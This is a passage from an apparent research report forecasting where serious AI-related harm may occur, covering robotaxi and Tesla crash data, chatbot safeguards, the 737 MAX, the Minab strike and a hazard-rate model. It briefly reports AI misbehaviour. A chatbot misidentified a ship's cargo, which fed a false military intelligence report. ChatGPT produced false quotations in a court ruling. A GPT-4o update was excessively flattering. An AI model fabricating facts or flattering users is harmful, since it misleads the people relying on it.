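The Waymo figures reported by Smart Cities Dive come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains how its researchers made the comparison fairer, since robotaxi companies report minor scrapes that most drivers would not, and around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes on public roads, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736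 to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

Waymo reports that over 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The first figure is close to the 81% that IIHS found independently in its smaller sample. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

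The poor figure for Tesla's robotaxis comes from Fortune (2026), which counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. If 22% of those were serious enough to report to the police, Tesla had about three such crashes, or roughly four per million miles. That would match human drivers and be three times Waymo's rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about one to 11 per million. NHTSA also changed its reporting threshold in 2025, so the share may be higher than 22%. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) says Tesla reported only two incidents in a later month, both caused by human drivers who hit a stopped or parked Tesla, but nobody can calculate a rate without that month's mileage.

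Tesla's claims for driver assistance are weaker still. In a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026), 10 of 11 traffic-safety researchers called the company's statistics misleading marketing. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with a national rate that included milder crashes. Comparing only airbag crashes reduces the claimed advantage from tenfold to threefold, according to heise's *Tesla FSD*. Even that comparison is biased in Tesla's favour, because its cars are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all American cars, and newer cars have better safety equipment.

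Tesla's *Article 39* page partly solves the problem of age by comparing Full Self-Driving with Teslas that people drive themselves. It reports a major collision rate 40% to 69% lower with the system on. But drivers choose when to use the system and may switch it off when the road gets difficult. Tesla also attributes a crash to the system only if it was active within the last five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds (letter from Senator Markey's office, 2026). If a driver takes over eight seconds before a crash, Tesla therefore doesn't attribute the crash to the system, even if the system caused the danger.

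#### What else could explain the difference

An earlier IIHS study shows how easily a comparison like this can go wrong. Jessica Cicchino found that Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash-avoidance equipment, a larger reduction than for Rogues with automatic braking alone. But the apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where drivers had little reason to use the automation. The difference was also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, which probably explains part of the result. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents more crashes than automatic braking alone.

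Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's driver assistance differ in many more ways than two versions of a Rogue do. Waymo owns and maintains its cars, fits them with more sensors and keeps them to areas it has mapped. Tesla sells its system to ordinary drivers, who can use it across the country and must stay attentive for hours while it drives. Robotaxis are used more narrowly partly because of a legal safeguard, the limits set by permits, and partly because of a business decision that Waymo might have made anyway.

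The difference between cities suggests that permits matter less than the company's own precautions. Compared with local human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. California had the strictest rules, while Arizona relied largely on companies to certify their own cars and Texas did not require a state permit during the study. If permits were the main cause of safety, Phoenix should not have had the largest reduction. Local traffic also affects these percentages, and Waymo may apply California's standards everywhere, so the comparison can't rule out that permits have an effect.

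Differences in recording can't easily explain why driver assistance has more known deaths, because its crashes are easier to miss. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia from federal investigators a month later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Its cars weren't designed to send crash data. Tesla has such data but routinely withholds crash details from the public as business secrets. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes and the company redacted the reasons. Better records would probably increase the number of deaths linked to driver assistance.

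Europe may soon provide a better test of approval before sale. The Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia have approved Full Self-Driving, which Americans can buy without such approval. Comparing European and American crashes per mile for Teslas of the same age on similar roads would hold the company and much of the technology constant. But European approval may be less demanding than it sounds. Tesla gave its disputed safety statistics to Dutch and Swedish regulators, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). The Dutch approval file is sealed, so outsiders can't see how much weight the regulator gave those statistics.

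### Chatbots before and after new safeguards

For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is to compare the same product before and after its safeguards changed. OpenAI has published such comparisons for its chatbot's replies, but no one appears to have measured deaths or injuries in the same way.

OpenAI's October 2025 model update failed far fewer of the company's test conversations about suicide and self-harm than the previous version. The company also estimated that poor replies in real use had fallen by 65% to 80% across several mental health topics. These results support the weak-defences explanation, because ChatGPT remained an open-ended product with much the same users. However, OpenAI produced the results itself, and they don't show how many deaths the update prevented, if any.

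The improvement can't be credited to the new state laws, because OpenAI's replies began to improve in August 2025, months before the New York and California laws on AI companions took effect. The company may have acted because it expected the laws, but it was also facing a lawsuit over Adam Raine's death and a lot of bad publicity. To measure the laws' effect, a study would need to compare users in California or New York with similar users elsewhere, but when a company makes the same change for the whole country, there is no such comparison group.

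The effect of Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for under-18s would be easier to isolate. Researchers could compare serious harms among its teenage users before and after November 2025, using adult users to check for other trends. The company has not published the data they would need. Teenagers may also have moved to other chatbots, so a fall in harm on Character.AI could overstate the ban's benefit.

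Incident databases can't yet show whether OpenAI's changes reduced serious harm. At least eight of the 11 chatbot entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 are dated before August 2025. The apparent sharp drop after the changes could be due to delays, because the editors were working through old cases and recent ones may not have become public. Even for self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. Several serious cases have also happened since the changes, including Bowen Wan's death in February 2026.

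Small numbers also make it hard to tell a real change from chance. Suppose a database normally records ten chatbot-related deaths a year and the total falls to five. Even if the underlying risk hadn't changed, the total would be five or fewer in about one year out of 15.

A company could learn far more by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users before releasing it to everyone. If 30,000 of ChatGPT's American users die by suicide each year, as estimated earlier, a one-year trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference of around 3% in the suicide rate. Researchers would have to link accounts to death records while protecting privacy, and the company would find it hard to justify withholding a promising safeguard for a year. A staggered release over a few weeks would be easier to defend, but could detect only much larger effects.

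The best direct evidence for the weak-defences explanation is still OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT's safeguards sharply reduced an agent's attacks in tests, though an agent blocked in a test may behave differently with real users.

### Are the weak domains simply young?

Another objection is that harm may lead to strict rules, rather than weak rules leading to harm. Governments often write strict safety rules after a disaster, so a domain may have strong defences because it was once dangerous. Chatbots may have weak defences mainly because they are new. On this view, weak rules and serious harm both result from a domain being new, and the weak rules may contribute little to the harm.

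History supports the objection. In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup. The syrup killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The law did not require the company to test the product for safety, and officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

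Aviation followed a similar path. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in airspace where pilots had to see and avoid each other, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which Eguiluz and colleagues credit with combining safety oversight and enforcement in one agency.

A dilemma identified by the scholar David Collingridge helps explain the pattern. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. Once the harms are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

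But age alone doesn't make a technology safe. In 1959, more than 50 years after the first powered flight, a departure was still over 1,000 times as likely to end in a fatal crash as it is today. Governments also sometimes regulate early. The United States began requiring licences for civilian reactors in 1954, three years before its first large nuclear power plant opened. California has required companies to report self-driving collisions since 2014, four years before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

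The strongest evidence against other explanations comes from thalidomide, a drug that reached West Germany and the United States at about the same time under different rules. West Germany had no system for approving drugs before sale when the company Grünenthal put thalidomide on the market in 1957. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe abnormalities, several thousand of them in West Germany. In the United States, the law passed after the sulfanilamide deaths required an application to the FDA. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence and never approved the drug. The FDA later identified 17 affected American babies, some of whose mothers had received samples from doctors testing the drug.

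Thalidomide was equally new in both countries, so its age can't explain the difference. The American rules, created after an earlier disaster, largely prevented another one. But this is only one drug, and luck played a part. Kelsey first worried about nerve damage in patients rather than harm to unborn children, and a less stubborn reviewer might have approved the drug. Congress strengthened the law again in 1962, so even a disaster that is largely prevented can lead to stricter rules.

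For AI, the useful comparisons are between products of similar age under different rules. Autopilot and driverless taxis both emerged in the 2010s, so age can't explain much of the difference between them. If chatbots become safer simply as companies gain experience, harm per user should fall gradually everywhere, including places that pass no new laws. If the laws matter, it should fall faster where they take effect, unless companies make the same changes worldwide. Until such evidence exists, the forecast for the next year or two is the same whether the cause is the products' youth or their weak defences. The two explanations differ mainly on whether stricter rules for a young product would change that forecast.

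### What each comparison supports

Together, the comparisons best support an explanation that combines weak technical defences, open-ended use and large numbers of users. There is less evidence that legal rules reduce AI harm.

| Comparison | Explanation it supports | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent model with and without ChatGPT's safeguards | Weak defences | OpenAI measured attempts in tests, not harm in use |
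| ChatGPT's replies before and after the 2025 updates | Weak defences | OpenAI assessed its own replies, and nobody measured deaths |
| AI devices with more and less clinical evidence before sale | Weak defences, slightly | The type of product explains much of the difference in recalls |
| Driver assistance and robotaxis | Weak defences or open-ended use | Crash definitions, roads, cars and the driver's role all differ |
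| Waymo in states with different permit rules | Neither strict permits nor any one of the five explanations | Local driving differs, and Waymo may use one standard everywhere |
| Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles as its fleet grew | Heavy use | It covers one company in one city |
| Machine-translation apps and chatbots | Open-ended use | Harm from a bad translation may go unnoticed |
| Airliner cockpits and reactor control rooms | Low adoption, possibly caused by strict defences | There is too little AI use to measure its safety |
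| Hospitals, with wide AI use but few documented deaths | Recording or strong defences, rather than low adoption | Doctors often check the output, and many harms may go unrecognised |
| Thalidomide in West Germany and the United States | Weak defences, rather than youth | It is one drug, and much depended on one reviewer |

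## Cases where established defences failed

The comparisons so far mostly test whether weaker defences go with more harm. A forecaster should also look for cases that count against this claim, where serious harm came from a domain that had built up its defences over decades. The two strongest candidates are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Both show how a dangerous fault can get past many checks, and a fault in an AI system could do so in some of the same ways. We can't use them to estimate how often established defences fail, because anyone who searches decades of records for failures will find some.

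### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new engines higher and further forward. That changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high and increased the risk of a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

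Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how it worked. Each MAX had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor registered too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

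In October 2018, after a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty reading caused its automatic flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the step that had saved the aircraft. The next day, with a different crew on board, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

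#### How MCAS got through certification

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Regulators allow a major failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the rule against relying on a single component applies only to catastrophic failures. The "major" classification therefore made a single sensor acceptable under the rules. The classification also depended on pilots reacting correctly within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

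One function can need very different severity grades depending on how it fails. In a 2014 email, Boeing staff also considered what would happen if MCAS stopped working, and called that failure minor if the crew received a warning and major if they didn't. In both crashes, MCAS acted when it shouldn't have.

Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. It had first designed the system for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped a second condition that had restricted when it could act. Senior managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The MAX's chief project engineer had approved the design without knowing that it relied on one sensor or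 could activate repeatedly.

The FAA certified the MAX as the 12th variant of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, which limited how much of the design it examined afresh. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", and the company presented it as an extension of an older trim system. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that the information reached separate groups in fragments. The panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have required an issue paper if they had seen the whole design, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA now also uses issue papers for new questions about machine learning.

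Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and eventually approved MCAS. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists this conflict of interest among the committee's main findings. In 2015 and 2016, one of these employees and several Boeing engineers raised concerns about the single sensor, false readings or repeated activation. They didn't tell the FAA, and no rule required them to.

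The FAA's own specialists had limited influence as well. On a different MAX safety question, managers overruled 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts. Enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification office fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019, as the agency turned to measures such as counselling and training. Democratic staff wrote the House report and had reason to be critical, but the international panel reached similar conclusions about how Boeing presented MCAS.

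#### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

A week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and then the FAA issued instructions for pilots that didn't mention MCAS. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a fix.

The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft and a life of 30 to 45 years. Using the shorter life gives

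15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 crash per 9,600 aircraft-years.

Airlines flew roughly 300 MAX aircraft in the four and a half months between the crashes, or about 110 aircraft-years. The FAA's figures implied about a 1% chance of a second crash in that time. That estimate was probably far too low, although one crash can't prove it wrong. The FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds, and a very similar assumption had failed in Boeing's simulator.

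The regime's powers to respond worked better, though too late to prevent the second crash. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and can't activate repeatedly on one false reading.

#### What conventional automation can show about AI

MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules specified by its programmers and learned nothing from data, so its victims don't count towards either threshold of AI harm. The crashes show how a top-scoring safety regime handled software that could act on bad data and left humans only seconds to correct it, but they can't show how often a learned model would fail, or in what way.

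Machine learning might get closer scrutiny than MCAS did, because it is harder to present a neural network as an old trim system. The risk of too little scrutiny is probably greater when a company adds a learned component to a familiar product and describes the change as small.

Aviation scores 16 out of 16 on the rubric, but its handling of MCAS deserves a lower score. Boeing did much of the assessment itself, put MCAS in a class exempt from the strictest target, kept it out of the pilots' manual and approved its redesign internally. Four of the five prevention scores would fall from 2 to 1, reducing the total to 12, or from 26 to 18 when prevention counts double, one point above nuclear weapons. A forecaster can't use these lower scores as a prediction, because they rely on what investigators learned after the crashes, but can ask in advance whether a new AI function is going through the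 whole process or only part of it.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab. The strike killed an estimated 150 or more people, including about 120 children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The US military was using AI on a large scale to select targets. Its main system, Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, enabling the military to hit more than 1,000 targets. The military also used Anthropic's Claude. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites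 sources who said such tools flagged potential targets for commanders. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* noted that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it used Claude.

The reported errors began when US Central Command made the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that didn't show the school, according to CNN's sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a later Los Angeles Times report, which found that an intelligence analyst had written a note identifying the site as a school. It also found that others missed the note and that the military's systems didn't share data with each other. The two accounts are compatible, since somebody could have known about the school without the information reaching the target file.

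People familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that humans were responsible. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both statements could be true even if AI made the strike more likely. AI could have played at least three different roles:

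- It may have passed on a bad coordinate that any older database would also have passed on, in which case it contributed little or nothing.
- It may have ranked the site as a target or failed to show the analyst's note, which would make it a direct contributor.
- It may have produced targets faster than people could check them.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams worked at the same time and planners had prepared some targets before the war.

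The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) attributed the quoted phrase to officials involved in the inquiry. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so its account needs confirmation from other sources. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

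For now, the forecaster should record Minab as a documented harm in which AI's contribution is unproved. To establish AI's role, investigators would need to publish who or what first proposed the site, what the software displayed about it, and whether a person checked the target before launch. The death toll is well above the upper threshold of 50.

#### Is military targeting a mature regime?

For generations, armed forces have had rules for choosing targets. The table applies the eight-question rubric to US targeting with AI support, as the rules stood just before the strike.

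| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof of safety before use | 1 | The Pentagon tests its own systems, and its special review of autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends targets |
| 2. Numerical safety target | 0 | Commanders estimate civilian deaths for planned strikes, but there is no published limit on how often they may hit the wrong target |
| 3. Limits on operation | 1 | The laws of war protect schools, but the military mostly enforces those laws on itself |
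| 4. Trained operators | 1 | Staff have military training, but safety procedures for AI differ between organisations |
| 5. Control of later changes | 1 | The Pentagon approves changes itself |
| 6. Compulsory reporting | 1 | Congress receives yearly reports on civilian deaths, but near misses mostly stay inside the military |
| 7. Independent investigation | 1 | The military investigates its own strikes |
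| 8. Power to withdraw | 1 | The power belongs to the Pentagon, which owns or licenses the software |
| **Total out of 16** | **7** | |

The weighted total is 11 out of 26. Both totals are just below the 8 and 12 for a medical device with 510(k) clearance. Someone grading these rules after the strike will be tempted to mark them down, so a more generous scoring is a useful check. Full marks for limits and training would raise the totals to 9 and 15, slightly above those for the medical device.

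Even under the generous version, targeting isn't a mature regime, because nobody outside the military has to investigate when a strike goes wrong. The long history of targeting rules therefore makes Minab look like stronger evidence against the claim than it is. If AI contributed, Minab still counts against a simple ranking, because targeting scores more than twice as high as consumer chatbots but had a far deadlier event.

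### The ship that American forces nearly boarded

In a near miss from the same war, a human check caught an AI error at a late stage. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report in the spring had falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

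Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The report's format probably helped the mistake spread, because readers of a standard intelligence report tend to assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence. The AI reproduced the format without weighing the evidence. The military and intelligence agencies also have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. It isn't known whether the analyst had permission to use the chatbot in this way.

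### Four routes past a strong defence

The first route is to class a function as minor because a person will catch its mistakes. Aviation's early uses of machine learning, such as the Collins Aerospace altitude adviser, rest partly on this reasoning. If pilots come to accept the advice without checking it, the function becomes more important but its class stays the same. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. That research didn't test pilots, whose training may protect them. A regulator could measure how often users correct planted errors, and raise the function's class if they start to miss them.

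A company can also win approval for a change because the product resembles an older one. Boeing did this for the MAX through an amended certificate, and most AI medical devices are approved this way through 510(k) clearance. The comparison saves work when the old evidence still applies, but it becomes dangerous when the new part can do something the old product couldn't, as with MCAS and perhaps the machine learning that Acclarent added to TruDi. It is better to judge a change by the worst the changed part could do than by how much of the product has changed.

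Delegating review to the maker is harder to avoid, because the maker usually understands the product best. The FAA could not have certified the MAX without Boeing's engineers, and AI developers have a similar advantage over governments. But the outside reviewer may never learn about a change that makes the original assessment wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI companies state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that those conclusions lapse when a key assumption no longer holds. Under such a rule, the 2016 redesign of MCAS would have reopened its safety assessment, but only if Boeing had disclosed the change or the reviewer had enough access to notice it.

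The fourth route avoids review completely, because an employee in a regulated workplace can use a general-purpose chatbot for work that its developer never had to prove it could do safely. In one documented case, a June 2025 ruling by federal judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix contained false quotations and other errors. He withdrew it the next month after a lawyer pointed them out. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals explained that a law-student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his office's rules, and that the court had released a draft by mistake. He had given staff those rules only by word of mouth, and has since put them in writing.

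Nobody was physically hurt, and the opposing lawyers, as the last check, caught the errors. Such errors are common enough that at least nine of the 19 entries in Atherton's group for legal, policy and news documents concern court filings or rulings. The entries' titles don't show how many of the lawyers and officials had permission to use AI. A hospital or power plant may have nobody whose job, like an opposing lawyer's, is to look for mistakes. Its list of approved AI products would also miss unapproved use, so a forecaster who relies on such lists will underestimate how much AI a strict domain uses.

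### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Sociologists have argued for decades about whether good organisation can prevent accidents in dangerous technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a university is complex but usually leaves people time to correct a mistake. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

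Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make a system less safe, because each one adds new interactions. MCAS is a good example, since Boeing added it partly to prevent stalls.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow expected. Their work, which became known as high-reliability research, covered US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They found that staff looked constantly for small failures, trained continually and backed each other up. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

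Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the good safety record to support the high-reliability view, but found many close calls. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. A high-reliability researcher could reply that people caught the mistake, as they did with the Chinese ship.

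Both theories have weaknesses as forecasting tools. Perrow gives no date or rate for the accidents he calls inevitable, so a long safe period can't refute his theory. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so it is hard to know whether those organisations' habits caused their success. Other organisations may have had the same habits and still suffered accidents.

| | Normal-accident theory | High-reliability research |
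|---|---|---|
| Main risk when a well-defended domain adds AI | New interactions, at a speed that leaves people no time to understand them | Staff stop looking for errors and defer to the software |
| Effect of an AI system that monitors for faults | It may introduce new kinds of failure | It may help, if people keep checking independently |
| Best precaution | Keep AI out of fast, complex functions, or slow the process down | Protect time for checking, and let anyone stop the operation |
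| Warning signs before an accident | Possibly none that anyone would recognise | Ignored reports, overruled experts and pressure to meet deadlines |

The 737 MAX crashes support parts of both Perrow's view and the high-reliability view. A false reading, repeated commands and a confusing set of alarms gave the pilots little time to understand the problem, as Perrow would expect. But relying on one sensor was a simple fault that Boeing employees had questioned years before the crashes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the main causes, which fits the high-reliability view better. At Minab, too, a warning reportedly didn't reach the people who needed it.

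The high-reliability view is more useful for forecasting the next year or two because forecasters can look for its warning signs now, such as staff cuts at the FDA and faster licensing at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These signs are weak evidence unless they are less common in organisations that don't have accidents. Investigators nearly always find ignored warnings after a disaster, but they seldom count them in places where nothing went wrong.

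## Turning the grades into a forecast

A grade ranks a domain's safety rules, but a forecast requires probabilities. To convert grades into probabilities, the forecaster has to estimate each domain's hazard rate, which is its expected number of harms a year.

### The model

Splitting the incident rate into three parts shows where defences come in:

hazard rate = exposure × dangerous failures per unit of use × share that the defences miss × chance that the harm passes the threshold.

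A dangerous failure is one that would cause serious harm if nothing stopped it, such as a chatbot telling someone with epilepsy to stop taking their medication. The missed share is the fraction of these failures that get past every defence. The last term depends mostly on how many people one failure can reach.

If the rates are constant and harms in different domains are independent, the chance that a particular domain is first is

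that domain's hazard rate ÷ the sum of all the hazard rates.

Each domain's chance of having the first harm is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. These proportions stay constant, so the chance doesn't depend on when the first harm happens. "First" means first after the forecast begins, since the first death involving AI happened long ago. The chance of at least one harm in any domain within t years is 1 − e^(−sum × t), where "sum" is the sum of the rates.

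### A worked example

Every number in this table is invented, except the percentages and yearly rates calculated from the others. A fatal event is one in which AI contributed to at least one death.

| Domain | Fatal events a year | Chance of having the next one | Chance that a fatal event kills 100 or more | Events with 100 or more deaths a year | Chance of having the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
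| Chatbots | 20 | 62% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 13% |
| Driver automation | 10 | 31% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 7% |
| Medical devices | 2 | 6% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 13% |
| Agents | 0.5 | 1.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 33% |
| Aviation | 0.001 | 0.003% | 1 in 2 | 0.0005 | 33% |
| **Total** | **32.5** | | | **0.0015** | |

The 20 for chatbots assumes 1.2 billion users, 1.67 potentially fatal failures a year for every 10 million of them, and defences that miss one failure in ten:

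1.2 billion × 1.67 ÷ 10 million × 0.1 ≈ 20.

If better safeguards halved the missed share, chatbots would have ten fatal events a year. The chance that the next fatal event involves a chatbot would fall from 62% to 44%, level with driver automation. It would fall by less than half because the total number of fatal events would also fall.

Many other combinations would also give 20. For example, there would be the same number of deaths if there were a fifth as many failures and the defences missed half of them. The forecaster therefore can't judge how good the defences are from death counts alone, and also needs test results. The 9% failure rate in OpenAI's own suicide and self-harm tests looks close to the invented 10%, but those tests used unusually hard cases.

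### Why the ranking reverses at 100 deaths

The right-hand columns use a threshold of 100 deaths in one event, which is easier to compare with published forecasts than the "more than 50" used earlier. Chatbots drop from first to joint third, and aviation rises from last to joint first with agents.

In this example, fatal events are 20,000 times as common for chatbots as for aviation. But a fatal aviation event is 50,000 times as likely as a fatal chatbot event to kill 100 people, because an airliner carries that many and a conversation usually has one user. Aviation is therefore 2.5 times as likely as chatbots to produce an event that kills 100 people. Agents seldom kill anyone in the example, but one that damaged a hospital network or a power grid could harm many people at once.

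Defence scores have no clear relationship with the new ranking, since the two leaders have the highest and lowest scores on the rubric. The ranking also depends heavily on the chance that a fatal chatbot event kills 100 people, which is too small for anyone to estimate to within a factor of ten. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, chatbots would lead again with 61%.

One way to constrain these guesses is to forecast a whole curve of death tolls instead of a single threshold. On the discussion forum LessWrong, a user called scrooge mcduck suggests starting from a power law, a pattern found in epidemics, wars and financial disasters. Under a power law, the chance that an event is at least n times as large as the minimum is n^(−a), so a higher a makes large events rarer. The invented chances correspond to a = 2.5 for chatbots and driver automation, a = 2 for medical devices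 and a = 1.5 for agents. Aviation doesn't fit, because the number of seats largely determines how many people die in a crash. Long before anything kills 100 people, data on events with three or ten deaths could help to estimate a, though a curve fitted to small events may not account for a new way of causing large ones.

### Where the assumptions fail

#### Rates change as use grows

Suppose that agents' rate of events with 100 or more deaths doubles every year while the other rates stay the same. Over five years the expected number for agents is

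0.0005 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 0.0155,

compared with 0.005 for the other four domains together. Agents' chance of having the first such event in that period rises from 33% to about 76%.

If a product gets safer as its use grows, harm grows more slowly than use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) has one index of incidents involving the most advanced AI and another of its use. Between 2023 and 2025, use grew about 19-fold and incidents almost fourfold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. A forecaster who had multiplied the 2023 incidents by the growth in use would have predicted about five times the actual number for 2025.

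The incident index is a rough measure because it combines news reports, lawsuits, banned accounts and companies' content moderation, and covers only three years. Trout and colleagues warn that it does not measure how severe the losses were. If agents take on more dangerous work, incidents per use could keep falling while deaths per use rise.

#### Defences fail together

The forecasting model also assumes that failures in different domains are independent. But chatbots, agents and business software increasingly run on the same few AI models, and Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one provider's model could affect thousands of products at once. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and withdrew the update about a week later.

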